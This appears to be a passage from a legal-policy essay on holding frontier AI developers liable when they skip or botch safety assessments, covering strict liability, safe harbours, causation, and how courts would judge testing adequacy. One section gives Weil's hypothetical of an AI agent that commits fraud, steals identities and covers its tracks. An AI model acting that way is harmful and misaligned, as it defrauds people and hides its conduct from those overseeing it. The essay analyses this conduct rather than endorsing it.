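The rule replaces a long argument about reasonable care with a simpler question, at least where the developer did no testing. It also answers Ramakrishnan's objection that general strict liability would discourage useful models, because a developer that assessed its programming tutor would not automatically have to pay when a pupil used the lessons to steal.

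However, strict liability could be far out of proportion to the omission. A developer might test its model for every danger except biological weapons, and then face strict liability for a cyberattack. The legislature could prevent this by borrowing the type-of-harm test from negligence per se, so that the developer is strictly liable only for the kinds of harm that the missing assessment should have covered. It could also reserve strict liability for assessments that the developer never made, and leave late or incomplete ones to civil penalties.

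The statute would also have to address criminal misuse, because a developer could still argue that the hacker, rather than the model, legally caused the injury. Unless the statute makes the developer liable for foreseeable misuse, the patient might establish fault but still lose on causation.

### Extra damages and personal liability for directors

A legislature could leave the rules of proof alone and raise the price of losing. Ramakrishnan lists four possibilities for legislatures to consider, each of which applies only after a developer has wrongfully caused harm:

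| What the developer failed to do | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Discover and disclose a harmful incident, or take reasonable steps to do so | Extra damages, payable to the victim or the government |
| Hire competent, credibly independent outsiders to investigate the relevant risks periodically | Extra damages, payable to the victim or the government |
| Hire such outsiders, where the harm is catastrophic | Officers and directors are personally liable to compensate for the harm |
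| Use a specific safety precaution that at least one comparable developer used, where the harm is catastrophic and the precaution might well have prevented it | Penalties or extra damages, and personal liability for officers and directors |

The second and third options come closest to penalizing a skipped assessment, but they concern outside investigators, so a developer that tested its model thoroughly but only in-house would still owe the extra sum. The first option applies to what a developer does after an incident, so it would not punish a failure to test before release.

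The fourth option could also cover assessments, if a court accepted that a particular test is a safety precaution. Suppose one laboratory tests whether its model can attack hospital networks and a comparable laboratory does not. After a catastrophic attack, the second laboratory and its directors could owe damages for omitting a test that its rival ran. This would give developers a reason to follow their rivals' safety practices. It would also make causation easier to prove, because the victim would need only a plausible case that the precaution would have prevented the harm. But one company's precaution may not suitably fit another company's model, so directors might adopt fashionable tests mainly to protect themselves.

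Under these options, the hospital patient would still have to prove negligence or another tort before she could collect anything extra. But they give her more reason to bring a difficult case, especially if the extra money goes to her rather than to the government.

A company's directors decide whether to skip an assessment, but normally the company alone pays the damages. A statute could make the directors personally liable. Ramakrishnan notes that directors can expect to lose money and standing if their company becomes insolvent, even if the government rescues it. Personal liability would add to that loss. Companies often promise to cover their directors' legal costs and buy insurance for them, so a statute would have to limit these arrangements to make directors pay with their own money. Personal liability might also lead cautious people to refuse to serve on the board, leaving the decisions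 to people who worry less.

Ramakrishnan thinks these options are worth studying but doubts they can remove the main weaknesses of liability, and so wants independent parties to check developers' work before harm occurs.

### Losing a safe harbour

A safe harbour rewards developers that comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes liability for harm as the stick and immunity as the carrot. A company earns immunity through measures such as outside audits and disclosure. In principle, a company with immunity can be open about its practices because it has less reason to fear that its documents will be used against it.

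American bills differ in what companies must do to gain protection from liability. Some state bills protect companies that follow recognised risk management practices, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have based protection on certification by state-approved private bodies.

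Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower federal safe harbour in 2025. PYMNTS reported that a developer could claim immunity only if it published its key design specifications and a model card, a short document on a model's abilities and limits. The immunity would cover only use by licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. A developer might be immune from a patient's claim if a doctor relied on the model's bad advice, but it would not be immune if a criminal used the model to hack the patient's hospital.

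Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill separate from the state's new audit law, would go much further. It would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer must have published safety and transparency reports and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

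SB 3444 makes immunity depend mainly on publication. A developer that published a safety protocol but skipped a test might therefore keep its immunity, unless the victims could prove that skipping the test was reckless. Recklessness is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness, so the bill could leave victims of a skipped assessment worse off than they are now. A safe harbour meant to encourage assessments would have to require the assessment itself, and preferably confirmation by an outsider.

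For more than 25 years, Michigan largely protected drug makers from product liability claims if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug. The state's legislature repealed that protection in 2023. Michigan's safe harbour at least depended on the FDA's review of the evidence, whereas SB 3444 would rely on reports that developers write about themselves.

A developer that loses a safe harbour returns to the ordinary liability rules, so the hospital patient would still have to prove a full negligence case. If those rules are so hard on victims that developers seldom pay damages, immunity is worth little and few developers will do much to earn it. A safe harbour therefore works best when developers outside it face a strict rule. If the legislature made every developer strictly liable except those that had completed the assessment, the result would be conditional strict liability.

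### Strict liability with or without an assessment

All five consequences make the assessment legally important. Weil, writing in Noema, and the Future of Life Institute would instead make developers strictly liable whether or not they had assessed the model. An assessment would then benefit the developer only by reducing the chance of harm.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill of July 2026 for state legislatures, follows this approach. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer would be strictly liable for any of the following, counted for most categories over a single event or 12 months:

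- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

These thresholds resemble those in Illinois's SB 3444. But after a disaster that kills 100 people, SB 3444 would protect a developer that had published its reports and had not been reckless, while the institute's bill would make that developer pay.

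The model bill gives victims a private right of action, individually or as a group. They would have to prove that a frontier model caused harm above the threshold, but not that the developer was careless or the model defective. The developer could not defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, victims could collect the full damages from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. A developer that published its model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm. Developers could not use contracts to shift the liability to customers.

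The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for this mainly on the grounds that frontier development remains very risky even with safeguards, and that victims cannot prove negligence when the relevant decisions took place inside a few laboratories. The second reason is a good argument against relying on ordinary negligence but a weaker one against the other designs, since presumptions, conditional strict liability and Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule also reduce what a victim must prove. The institute's bill goes further because it also covers people harmed by a model that passed its assessment.

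The bill's high thresholds also leave gaps. If the attack on the hospital injured one patient and did not significantly disrupt critical infrastructure, the patient would have to rely on claims under existing law, which the bill preserves but does not strengthen. The attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, with no cap where critical infrastructure is affected. But the bill does not require developers to assess their models, so skipping tests would not by itself violate it.

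Ramakrishnan also defends negligence because the two sides must argue about what the developer knew and did, which can reveal useful information. A strict liability case may end without anyone examining the missing assessment. However, victims in a negligence case may have to spend years obtaining that information before they receive any money.

Recent federal proposals also concentrate on the harm. In October 2026 Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. But existing law may not cover AI agents that act on their own, according to experts cited by Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Members of Congress have responded with several bills:

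- The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, treats AI systems as products. Drug & Device Law (2025), a legal blog, identifies four grounds for a claim in it: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. A skipped assessment could serve as evidence for the first two.
- A bill by senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, in both civil and criminal law, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported.
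- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, short for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that their agents cause, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Trahan released it in October 2026 as a discussion draft.

Trahan had already covered audits in a separate draft, the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), large frontier developers would have to undergo outside audits and could face civil penalties and court orders if they refused. Congress could connect the two drafts by giving victims a presumption against any developer that avoided its audit.

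### Case A under different rules

The earlier example shows how much the choice of rule matters to a developer that considers only its own money. In Case A, the assessment and fixes cost $100 million and reduce the probability of a $20 billion cyberattack from 1% to 0.4%.

Suppose first that a developer that completes the assessment owes nothing if an attack happens anyway. This is more generous to developers than current negligence law, under which obeying a statute helps a defendant but usually does not guarantee that it wins. A developer that skips the assessment faces expected damages of $200 million (1% of $20 billion) if victims always win. If they win only 40% of the time, expected damages fall to $80 million, and skipping the assessment saves the developer an expected $20 million.

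A presumption that raised the victims' success rate to 80% would increase expected damages to $160 million, making the assessment cheaper than skipping it. The two choices would cost the same at a success rate of 50%.

Under unconditional strict liability, the developer pays for attacks even if it did the assessment. If victims always win, the assessment costs $100 million and reduces expected damages from $200 million to $80 million, for an expected net saving of $20 million.

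| Rule | Expected damages if the developer skips | Expected damages if it complies | Gain from complying, after the $100 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, victims win 40% | $80 million | $0 | −$20 million |
| Negligence with a presumption, victims win 80% | $160 million | $0 | $60 million |
| Conditional strict liability, victims always win | $200 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Unconditional strict liability, victims always win | $200 million | $80 million | $20 million |
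| Unconditional strict liability, victims win 80% | $160 million | $64 million | −$4 million |

Conditional strict liability gives the developer a much stronger reason to do the assessment, because a developer that complies has no liability. Unconditional strict liability fails in this example once victims lose one case in five, which could easily happen because they must still prove causation.

Doubling the damages for a skipped assessment would have the same effect as the presumption. At a 40% success rate, the expected cost of skipping would rise from $80 million to $160 million. But the doubled award would be $40 billion, which is everything the developer can pay, so tripling the damages would not raise the expected cost any further.

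Conditional strict liability does worse once the developer has complied. Victims bear the remaining $80 million of expected harm. Suppose a further safeguard costs $10 million and halves the remaining probability of an attack, reducing expected harm by $40 million. A developer under unconditional strict liability would buy the safeguard if victims always won, but one with immunity would save nothing by buying it.

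Conditional strict liability can also enforce an assessment that is not worth its cost. If the cost rose to $130 million, it would exceed the $120 million of harm the assessment prevented, but a developer facing $200 million in damages would still do the assessment. Unconditional strict liability would let the developer skip it and pay for any harm. A legislature that trusts its own judgement about which tests are necessary may prefer conditional liability, but unconditional liability is safer if the required tests may turn out to be useless.

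A legislature could combine the two approaches by making every developer strictly liable and adding a civil penalty for skipping the assessment. In the last row of the table, where skipping is $4 million cheaper, a $10 million penalty would change the developer's decision if the state were certain to discover the omission and collect.

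## Proving that the missing assessment caused the harm

Causation heavily affects how often victims win, because even a plainly careless developer can argue that testing would not have prevented the harm. If the court accepts that argument in an ordinary negligence case, the victim receives no damages.

### Two separate questions

The hospital patient has to show that the model caused her injury, meaning that the criminal could not have carried out the attack without it. She also has to show that she would not have been injured if the developer had assessed the model. Scholars sometimes call this second requirement "tortious-aspect causation" because she must connect her injury to the wrongful part of the developer's conduct.

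Suppose a speeding car hits a child who has run into the road. If the driver could not have stopped in time even at the speed limit, the car caused the injury but the speeding did not.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the defendant had behaved properly. Abraham (2013), in *Self-Proving Causation*, points out that courts can therefore only infer causation from the circumstances. When a driver runs a red light and hits someone, the inference is practically certain. With a skipped assessment, the patient has to establish three things:

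- The assessment would have revealed the danger.
- The developer would have acted on the result, for instance by adding safeguards or delaying the release.
- Those measures would have prevented her injury.

In a civil case, the patient must normally show that her claim is more likely true than not, so small doubts about each step can together defeat it. If each of the three steps has an 80% probability, given that the earlier steps hold, the whole chain has a probability of 51% and she narrowly succeeds. At 79% per step, the figure falls to 49% and she loses. Few juries would do this calculation, but the developer's lawyers can challenge every step.

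### Weil's argument and Ramakrishnan's reply

Weil argues that the requirement to prove causation will defeat many negligence claims. In Ramakrishnan's account of the argument, a victim may be able to prove that a developer should have tested its model more, but not that more testing would have prevented the injury, because nobody can trace the connection through the model's inner workings. This is one of Weil's reasons for preferring strict liability.

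*The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that a user tells to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The user did nothing wrong, so the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the theft. Identifying one may be impossible.

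Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, to deal with such cases. The victims would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a legal wrong if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen the conduct. The developer would then have to pay, whether or not an assessment would have prevented the harm.

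In an interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil conceded that negligence claims will sometimes succeed, for example if Anthropic and Google DeepMind take a standard precaution and Meta does not. A statute that requires a risk assessment helps the victim in the same way, by specifying a precaution the developer should have taken. But the victim still has to show that the assessment would have prevented the harm.

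Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the rules of proof when those rules would otherwise shut out a whole category of plausible claims. One example is the "heeding presumption". If a drug company fails to warn of a side effect, an injured patient can rarely prove that she would have followed a warning she never received. Some courts therefore presume that she would have, unless the company shows otherwise. Courts changed the rules much more radically in asbestos cases, where ordinary proof would have made it very hard for people with cancer to recover damages from any manufacturer.

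Courts are especially lenient about proof of causation when the defendant's fault is clear. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard, and the crew noticed he was missing more than five hours after they had last seen him. The captain made no attempt to rescue him. The shipowner had to pay full damages, although a search might well have failed. Ramakrishnan adds that juries usually give one verdict on the whole case, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weaker evidence of causation.

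The patient could also avoid having to prove this chain by arguing that the developer was negligent to release the model at all. She would then not need to show what an assessment would have found. Ramakrishnan thinks courts would consider this argument, and cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision holding that a company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Weil expects courts to focus on narrower failures, such as a skipped assessment, which are easier to prove but harder to connect to her injury.

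### The overdose case

The case that best fits a skipped assessment concerns a drug overdose. In 1989, staff at a US naval hospital mistakenly told Patricia Zuchowicz to take 1,600 milligrams of Danocrine a day, twice the maximum dose. She took that amount for a month and the maximum dose for about two more months. Doctors later diagnosed her with a rare and fatal lung disease, and she died in 1991. The government admitted negligence but denied that the overdose had caused the disease. Nobody had formally studied such high doses or linked the drug to the disease.

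In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi considered separately whether the drug Danocrine had made a patient ill and whether the overdose had. A lung specialist had ruled out the other drugs known to cause her disease, and her symptoms had begun soon after she started taking Danocrine, which was enough to blame the drug. But the normal dose might have had the same effect, and the government was liable only for harm caused by the excess.

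Calabresi relied on a general rule to connect the overdose to the disease. If an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a judge or jury may infer that the negligence caused it. The defendant can then offer evidence that it did not. In an older case about a night-time collision, for example, the driver of a vehicle without lights could have tried to show that a full moon had lit the road. The appeals court upheld an award of more than $1 million to Zuchowicz's estate.

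This rule is weaker than the statutory presumptions discussed earlier. Abraham reads the decision as allowing a jury to find causation, but not requiring it to, even if the defendant offers no evidence.

### How far these cases carry over

The heeding presumption helps the patient prove only that the developer would have acted on the test result. The patient may not need much help with that, because a developer that claims it would have ignored its own testers comes close to admitting recklessness, which could expose it to punitive damages. The presumption does not establish that the test would have revealed the danger or that the safeguards would have worked.

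*Zuchowicz* is closer, because the hospital gave a larger dose than anyone had properly tested, much as a developer might release an unassessed model. But Abraham considers the decision almost unique. Everyone knows that unlit stairs increase the risk of a fall, whereas in *Zuchowicz* it was merely possible that the larger dose had increased the risk of the disease. Abraham also suspects that the result depended on the specialist, who testified under pressure that the overdose was responsible. The hospital patient would probably need an expert willing to give similar testimony about the missing test.

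Abraham also considers the inference weak when the careless act creates many different dangers, as speeding does. A full assessment covers everything from biological weapons to deception, so knowing that a developer skipped it does little to explain why one hospital was attacked. The patient would do better to show that the developer omitted the test for cyberattacks.

The inference of causation is also weak when an act is negligent mainly because the possible harm is enormous, rather than because the act makes the harm much more likely. This is a serious problem for frontier models, since legislatures require assessments largely out of fear of catastrophes. But a harm's rarity does not by itself weaken the inference. An assessment that reduces a risk from 0.1% to 0.04% removes 60% of it, just like one that reduces a risk from 1% to 0.4%. A plaintiff will struggle to prove causation when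 the assessment would have removed only a small share of the risk.

A developer that did some testing is in a much better position than one that did none. In one case, a cruise ship passenger slipped in a bathtub that had too few adhesive strips. The court refused to infer that more strips would have prevented the fall, because she could not show that she had been standing on a bare patch. Abraham thinks she might have won if there had been no strips.

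The most useful precedent for the patient may be *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Ramakrishnan also cites. After a drowning at a hotel pool with no lifeguard, California's highest court made the hotel disprove causation. A lifeguard might have prevented the death, and could also have testified about how it happened. Similarly, a developer that skips a risk assessment deprives the victim of a check that might have prevented the harm and of a record of what the model could do.

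However, experts can test an AI model after the harm, unlike a drowned swimmer. In the interview with Filan, Weil suggested evaluating models after an accident to estimate how much worse it could have been. Experts could investigate causation in the same way by running the missing test on a stored copy of the model, adding the safeguard that the test would have prompted, and repeating the criminal's requests. They would have to use methods available at the time of release, and they could not recreate the managers' decisions. But if such a test is possible and the patient's lawyers have not tried it, a court has less reason to relax the rules for her.

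All this suggests that the patient's case would probably reach a jury if the criminal clearly used the model and the developer had run no test for cyberattacks. If the developer had run a poor test, she would have much less support for her claim.

### What the numbers show

In Case A, the assessment reduces the probability of a $20 billion attack from 1% to 0.4%. Imagine 1,000 releases like this one. Without an assessment, ten lead to an attack, whereas only four would have with one. Six of the ten attacks therefore happened because the developer skipped the assessment, though nobody can tell which six. For each attack, the probability that the omission caused it is 60%, which is more likely than not, so the victims of all ten can recover full damages.

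Now suppose the assessment would have reduced the risk only to 0.7%. Seven of the ten attacks would have happened anyway, so the probability that the omission caused any particular attack is 30%. The victims of all ten attacks lose, including the victims of the three attacks that an assessment would have prevented.

A presumption of causation helps victims when nobody can establish how many attacks the assessment would have prevented. It does not help if the developer can prove that seven attacks in ten would have happened anyway, because that proof rebuts the presumption.

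Courts could instead award damages in proportion to the probability that the omission caused the harm. If an attack did $20 billion in damage, the victims would receive $12 billion if that probability was 60% and $6 billion if it was 30%. The table shows what a developer that skips the assessment can expect to pay per release, assuming that victims can prove the model's role and always sue.

| Rule | Assessment cuts risk to 0.4% | Assessment cuts risk to 0.7% |
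|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof, figures known | $200 million | $0 |
| Ordinary proof, figures unknown | $0 | $0 |
| Presumption, figures known | $200 million | $0 |
| Presumption, figures unknown | $200 million | $200 million |
| Proportional damages, figures known | $120 million | $60 million |
| Extra harm caused by skipping the assessment | $120 million | $60 million |

Only proportional damages match the extra harm in both columns. The assessment costs $100 million, so it is worth doing if it prevents $120 million of expected harm but not if it prevents $60 million. A developer facing proportional damages would do the assessment only when it is worth the cost. Under a presumption with unknown figures, the developer would pay for it even when it is not.

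Ordinary proof can also fail in the opposite direction, by letting a careless developer avoid liability. If an attack would cause $40 billion of harm, an assessment that reduces its probability from 1% to 0.7% prevents $120 million in expected harm and is worth the cost. But the probability that the omission caused any given attack is still 30%, so victims always lose and the developer saves money by skipping the assessment. Abraham, borrowing a term from the law professor Saul Levmore, calls this a "recurring miss", in which a defendant's carelessness keeps causing a certain proportion of injuries but the defendant never pays for any of them.

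Courts already use similar methods in two areas. In some medical cases, a doctor who reduces a patient's chance of survival owes damages for the lost chance. In cases about DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy, the victims often could not identify the manufacturer, so some courts made each manufacturer pay according to its market share. Courts might hesitate to extend either method to AI without a statute.

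Proportional damages give some victims too little and others too much. If an assessment would have prevented three of ten attacks and every victim receives 30% of their losses, the victims of the three preventable attacks are undercompensated, while the victims of the other seven receive money for harm the omission did not cause. The percentage is also an estimate. An expert could compare the model with all untested models, or only with those that have similar hacking abilities, and get different results. Abraham calls this the reference-class problem and notes that the law has no general principles for solving it.

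### When a criminal misuses the model

If the criminal reached the model through the developer's own service, the developer's logs may show what the criminal asked for and received. The patient can use them to prove that the model helped. But she also has to show that the criminal would have failed without it, which is hard if the criminal was already a skilled hacker. The same dispute can arise when nobody misuses a model. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a user's suicide, OpenAI points to an existing mental illness.

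The patient then has to show that the assessment would have stopped this criminal. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the test would have revealed the model's hacking ability, a 95% chance that the developer would have acted, and an 80% chance that its safeguards would have blocked the criminal. Multiplying these gives a 68% chance that the assessment would have prevented the harm, which is enough. But if 30% of blocked criminals would have succeeded with another company's model, the figure falls to 48%. A case against any one developer therefore becomes harder to win as the alternatives available to criminals improve.

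Even then, the court may decide that the criminal's act breaks the legal connection between the developer and the injury. That conclusion is less convincing if the law required a test for cyberattacks, because the legislature ordered the test expecting criminals to misuse models. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of a model it had published, but not if its publication helped Chinese laboratories catch up, which pressured OpenAI into releasing a model too hastily, and that model caused harm.

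Even under conditional strict liability, the patient would have to prove that the model contributed to the harm. Ramakrishnan speculates that judges might examine that proof more strictly if victims no longer had to prove fault. That seems less likely under conditional strict liability, because the court would still hear that the developer had skipped the assessment.

### When nobody can trace the model

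Suppose the criminal downloaded an openly released model and ran it on a private computer. The developer would have no logs, so the patient may be unable to show which model the criminal used unless the police find the computer or the criminal confesses.

*Williams v. Utica College* (2006) suggests how a court might respond. A student was assaulted in a dormitory with poor security, but nobody knew whether the attacker was another resident or an intruder whom better security might have kept out. Calabresi, who had written the *Zuchowicz* opinion, refused to infer that the poor security had caused the assault. Abraham attributes the different results partly to the presence of another plausible cause in *Williams*. In the patient's case, every other capable open model is another plausible cause.

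Suppose investigators narrow the search to four open models, each equally likely to have been used, and only one developer had skipped its assessment. The probability that the criminal used that developer's model is 25%, so the patient loses before the court considers what an assessment would have changed. A presumption that the omission caused the harm would not help her, because she must first prove that the model was involved. If the assessment would have removed 60% of the risk, fully proportional damages would give her 15% of her loss (25% × 60%).

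Her case would be stronger if all four developers had skipped their assessments. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two people carelessly fired guns towards the plaintiff, who could not show whose shot had hit him. The court required each shooter to prove that he had not caused the injury. A court could do the same with four careless developers, or divide the damages among them by market share, as in the DES cases. But DES manufacturers sold much the same drug, while AI models differ in ability and safeguards, so a hacker might not choose the most popular one.

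Even if the patient identifies the model, she has to show that the assessment would have led to a measure that prevented the harm. Users can remove many safeguards from an open model, so the developer might have had to keep the weights private. She would therefore need evidence that a bad result would have stopped the developer from publishing them, such as a company policy against publishing models with dangerous hacking abilities.

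Because open models are hard to trace, developers also have a reason to publish the weights, even though this increases the risk of misuse. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury may decide that publishing the weights was itself careless. Strict liability does not offset it, because the choice between open and restricted release would not affect whether the developer was liable for traceable harm.

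## How a court would judge whether an assessment was adequate

A developer that ran no tests for cyberattacks has little to say in its defence, but disputes will more often involve a developer that ran some. Its lawyers will present a long report, and a hospital patient injured by a cyberattack will argue that the report was worth very little. A judge or jury with no training in machine learning must then decide whether a reasonable developer would have done more.

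### Five ways to fall short

| Problem | What a court can learn from records | What needs expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The developer rushed the assessment | The planned and actual schedule, cancelled tests, staff objections | Whether more time would have made a difference |
| It tested an earlier version | Which version it tested and how it changed the model afterwards | Whether those changes could have added a dangerous ability |
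| It began internal use first | The dates of the first use and the first test | Usually little |
| Its tests were too weak | The number of attempts, and the tools and time the testers had | Whether competent testers would have tried harder |
| It ignored the results | What the testers reported and what managers then approved | Whether the managers had a sound reason to disagree |

Timing is the easiest of these to settle. If a statute requires an assessment before a model's first internal use, a court can use access logs to establish when employees started using the model and test files to establish when testing began. The parties may still argue about whether "use" includes an engineer trying a half-trained model for an afternoon, or only something more substantial, such as a company letting thousands of copies write its software. But judges are used to deciding what a statute means.

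Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so they may test a different version from the one they sell. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had run some safety tests on earlier versions of its models. OpenAI replied that those versions were basically identical to the final ones. Training records can show exactly what changed, but an expert would have to explain whether the change mattered. A few extra days of training on computer code might make a model capable of hacking, while a few days of training it to be more polite are unlikely to.

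A short assessment can still be adequate, since automated tests that took a month in 2023 may now run overnight. The patient's best evidence of a rushed assessment would be the developer's own plan. If the plan set aside three months and the developer released the model after one, she can ask why it didn't use the other two. Without such a plan, she needs an expert to say how long the work should have taken.

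Weak tests are the hardest problem for a court, because the paperwork may look complete. Suppose a model can break into a hospital network in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries once has a 5% chance of seeing it succeed, while one who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success. Both can truthfully write that they tested the model for this ability, and few jurors would notice the difference unless an expert pointed it out. A real attacker can try hundreds of times, and may give the model better tools or more time than the testers did.

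A developer that does the assessment properly and then ignores it is in the worst legal position. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had exposed the weakness of the fuel system, and fixes were available for a few dollars per car. But managers do not have to accept every warning. If one tester wants to delay a release and four others disagree for good reasons, the developer may be entitled to go ahead.

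### Weighing the cost of testing against the risk

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo. Nobody was on board to raise the alarm. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of that harm (L). The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution when B is less than P × L. Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours.

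Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the modern version of the formula compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it avoids. For a poor assessment, the precaution is the extra testing the developer left out. Suppose that in Cases A and B the developer could choose between the full assessment, which costs $100 million, and a shorter one, which costs $30 million and finds fewer problems.

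| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the attack happens | $20 billion | $500 billion |
| Probability with no assessment | 1% | 0.1% |
| Probability after the short assessment | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Probability after the full assessment | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Expected harm avoided by the short assessment | $80 million | $200 million |
| Further harm avoided by the full assessment | $40 million | $100 million |
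| Extra cost of the full assessment | $70 million | $70 million |

In Case A, the extra testing costs $70 million and avoids only $40 million of expected harm, so the short assessment was reasonable. In Case B, the same testing avoids $100 million, so the developer should have done the full assessment. The formula counts the whole $500 billion, even though the developer could never pay it, because reasonable care depends on the danger to others, not on the defendant's wealth.

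Nobody knows these figures. The extra testing in Case A removes a fifth of the original risk, and it is worth its cost only if the original probability of an attack exceeds 1.75%. An expert who estimates that probability at 1% will therefore defend the developer, while one who estimates it at 2% will condemn it, and no data can show who is right because such an attack has never happened. Juries rarely do this arithmetic anyway. Lawyers instead use the formula to argue that the test was cheap, the danger was enormous, and the developer had been warned.

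If a statute requires a specific amount of testing, such as 50 attempts at each type of attack, and the developer made one, the court does not have to weigh costs. But if the statute requires an "appropriate" or "reasonable" assessment, the court has to use something like the Hand formula.

### Custom, standards and the developer's own rules

Courts often look at what other companies do instead of guessing at probabilities. If every comparable laboratory lets its testers make hundreds of attempts and one laboratory allows three, a jury can be suspicious without understanding the statistics. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence.

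Following the custom is a weaker defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand, who also wrote this opinion, held the owners liable because an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a new and useful device.

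In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's highest court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient for glaucoma sooner, even though they had followed the standard practice of their profession. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, of whom about one in 25,000 had the disease. Barbara Helling was 32 when her doctors finally tested her, and she had already lost much of her sight. The court held the doctors liable because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. The decision is unusual, since courts normally defer to doctors about medical practice. But AI developers have less claim to that deference because they have no comparable tradition of professional duties to the people their work affects.

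Custom is also an unreliable guide when only a few companies build frontier models. If three laboratories shortened their tests in the same year because each feared competition from the others, the shorter tests could become the custom. *The T.J. Hooper* lets a court reject such a custom. Weil predicts that a developer will probably escape liability if it carries out the standard tests, but this may therefore be too pessimistic where a better test was cheap and well known.

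Published standards are more stable than industry custom because a company cannot lower them by spending less on its own assessments. They can come from a standards body, a government institute or a code of practice such as the European one. A court can compare the developer's work with the standard line by line, although many AI standards describe management processes and do not specify how hard testers should try to break a model. Following a standard, like obeying a statute, is seldom a complete defence unless a legislature has created something like a safe harbour.

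The developer's own safety framework may be the patient's most useful benchmark. If the developer promised in it that outside experts would test every new model for hacking ability, and nobody outside the company tested this one, she can show the jury that the developer broke its promise. American courts usually admit this sort of evidence, but most do not treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard of care, partly because that would punish companies for setting themselves strict rules. SB 53 changes this somewhat, because a large developer that breaks its framework also breaks the statute. Even then, a developer that promised very little may have followed its framework and still been careless.

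### Getting an expert before the jury

The patient needs an expert to explain most of this, and a judge has to let the expert testify. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to admit scientific testimony only if it rests on reliable methods. Judges may consider:

- whether anyone can test the expert's theory, and whether anyone has;
- whether other scientists have reviewed and published it;
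- how often the method gives wrong answers;
- whether standards control its use;
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

The Court later applied the same approach to engineers and other technical experts. It also left judges free to decide which of these factors matter in a particular case.

Suppose the patient's expert wants to testify that three more weeks of red-teaming would have revealed the model's hacking ability. The developer's lawyers would ask how often three weeks of red-teaming reveals such things, and the expert would have no good figure. The judge might exclude the opinion as guesswork. The expert would do much better to run the missing tests on a stored copy of the model, as experts could also do to prove causation, and report the results. The other side could then repeat the tests. The same rule applies to the developer's experts, so any who want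 to testify that the original tests were sensitive enough should have some evidence of how much those tests miss.

*Daubert* binds federal courts and many states follow it, but the three states with frontier AI laws, New York, Illinois and California, do not. Their courts ask whether experts in the field generally accept a new scientific method. California judges must also exclude speculative opinions. General acceptance is an awkward test for AI evaluation because the best method may be six months old, and many of the people whose acceptance would count work for the companies that might be sued.

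### What environmental reviews can teach

American judges already review long technical assessments in another area. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must prepare an environmental impact statement before it approves a project that would significantly affect the environment, such as a highway or a dam. Opponents can challenge the statement in court. Judges check whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences, but they do not rule on whether the project is a good idea. An agency that has properly studied the environmental damage may still approve the project.

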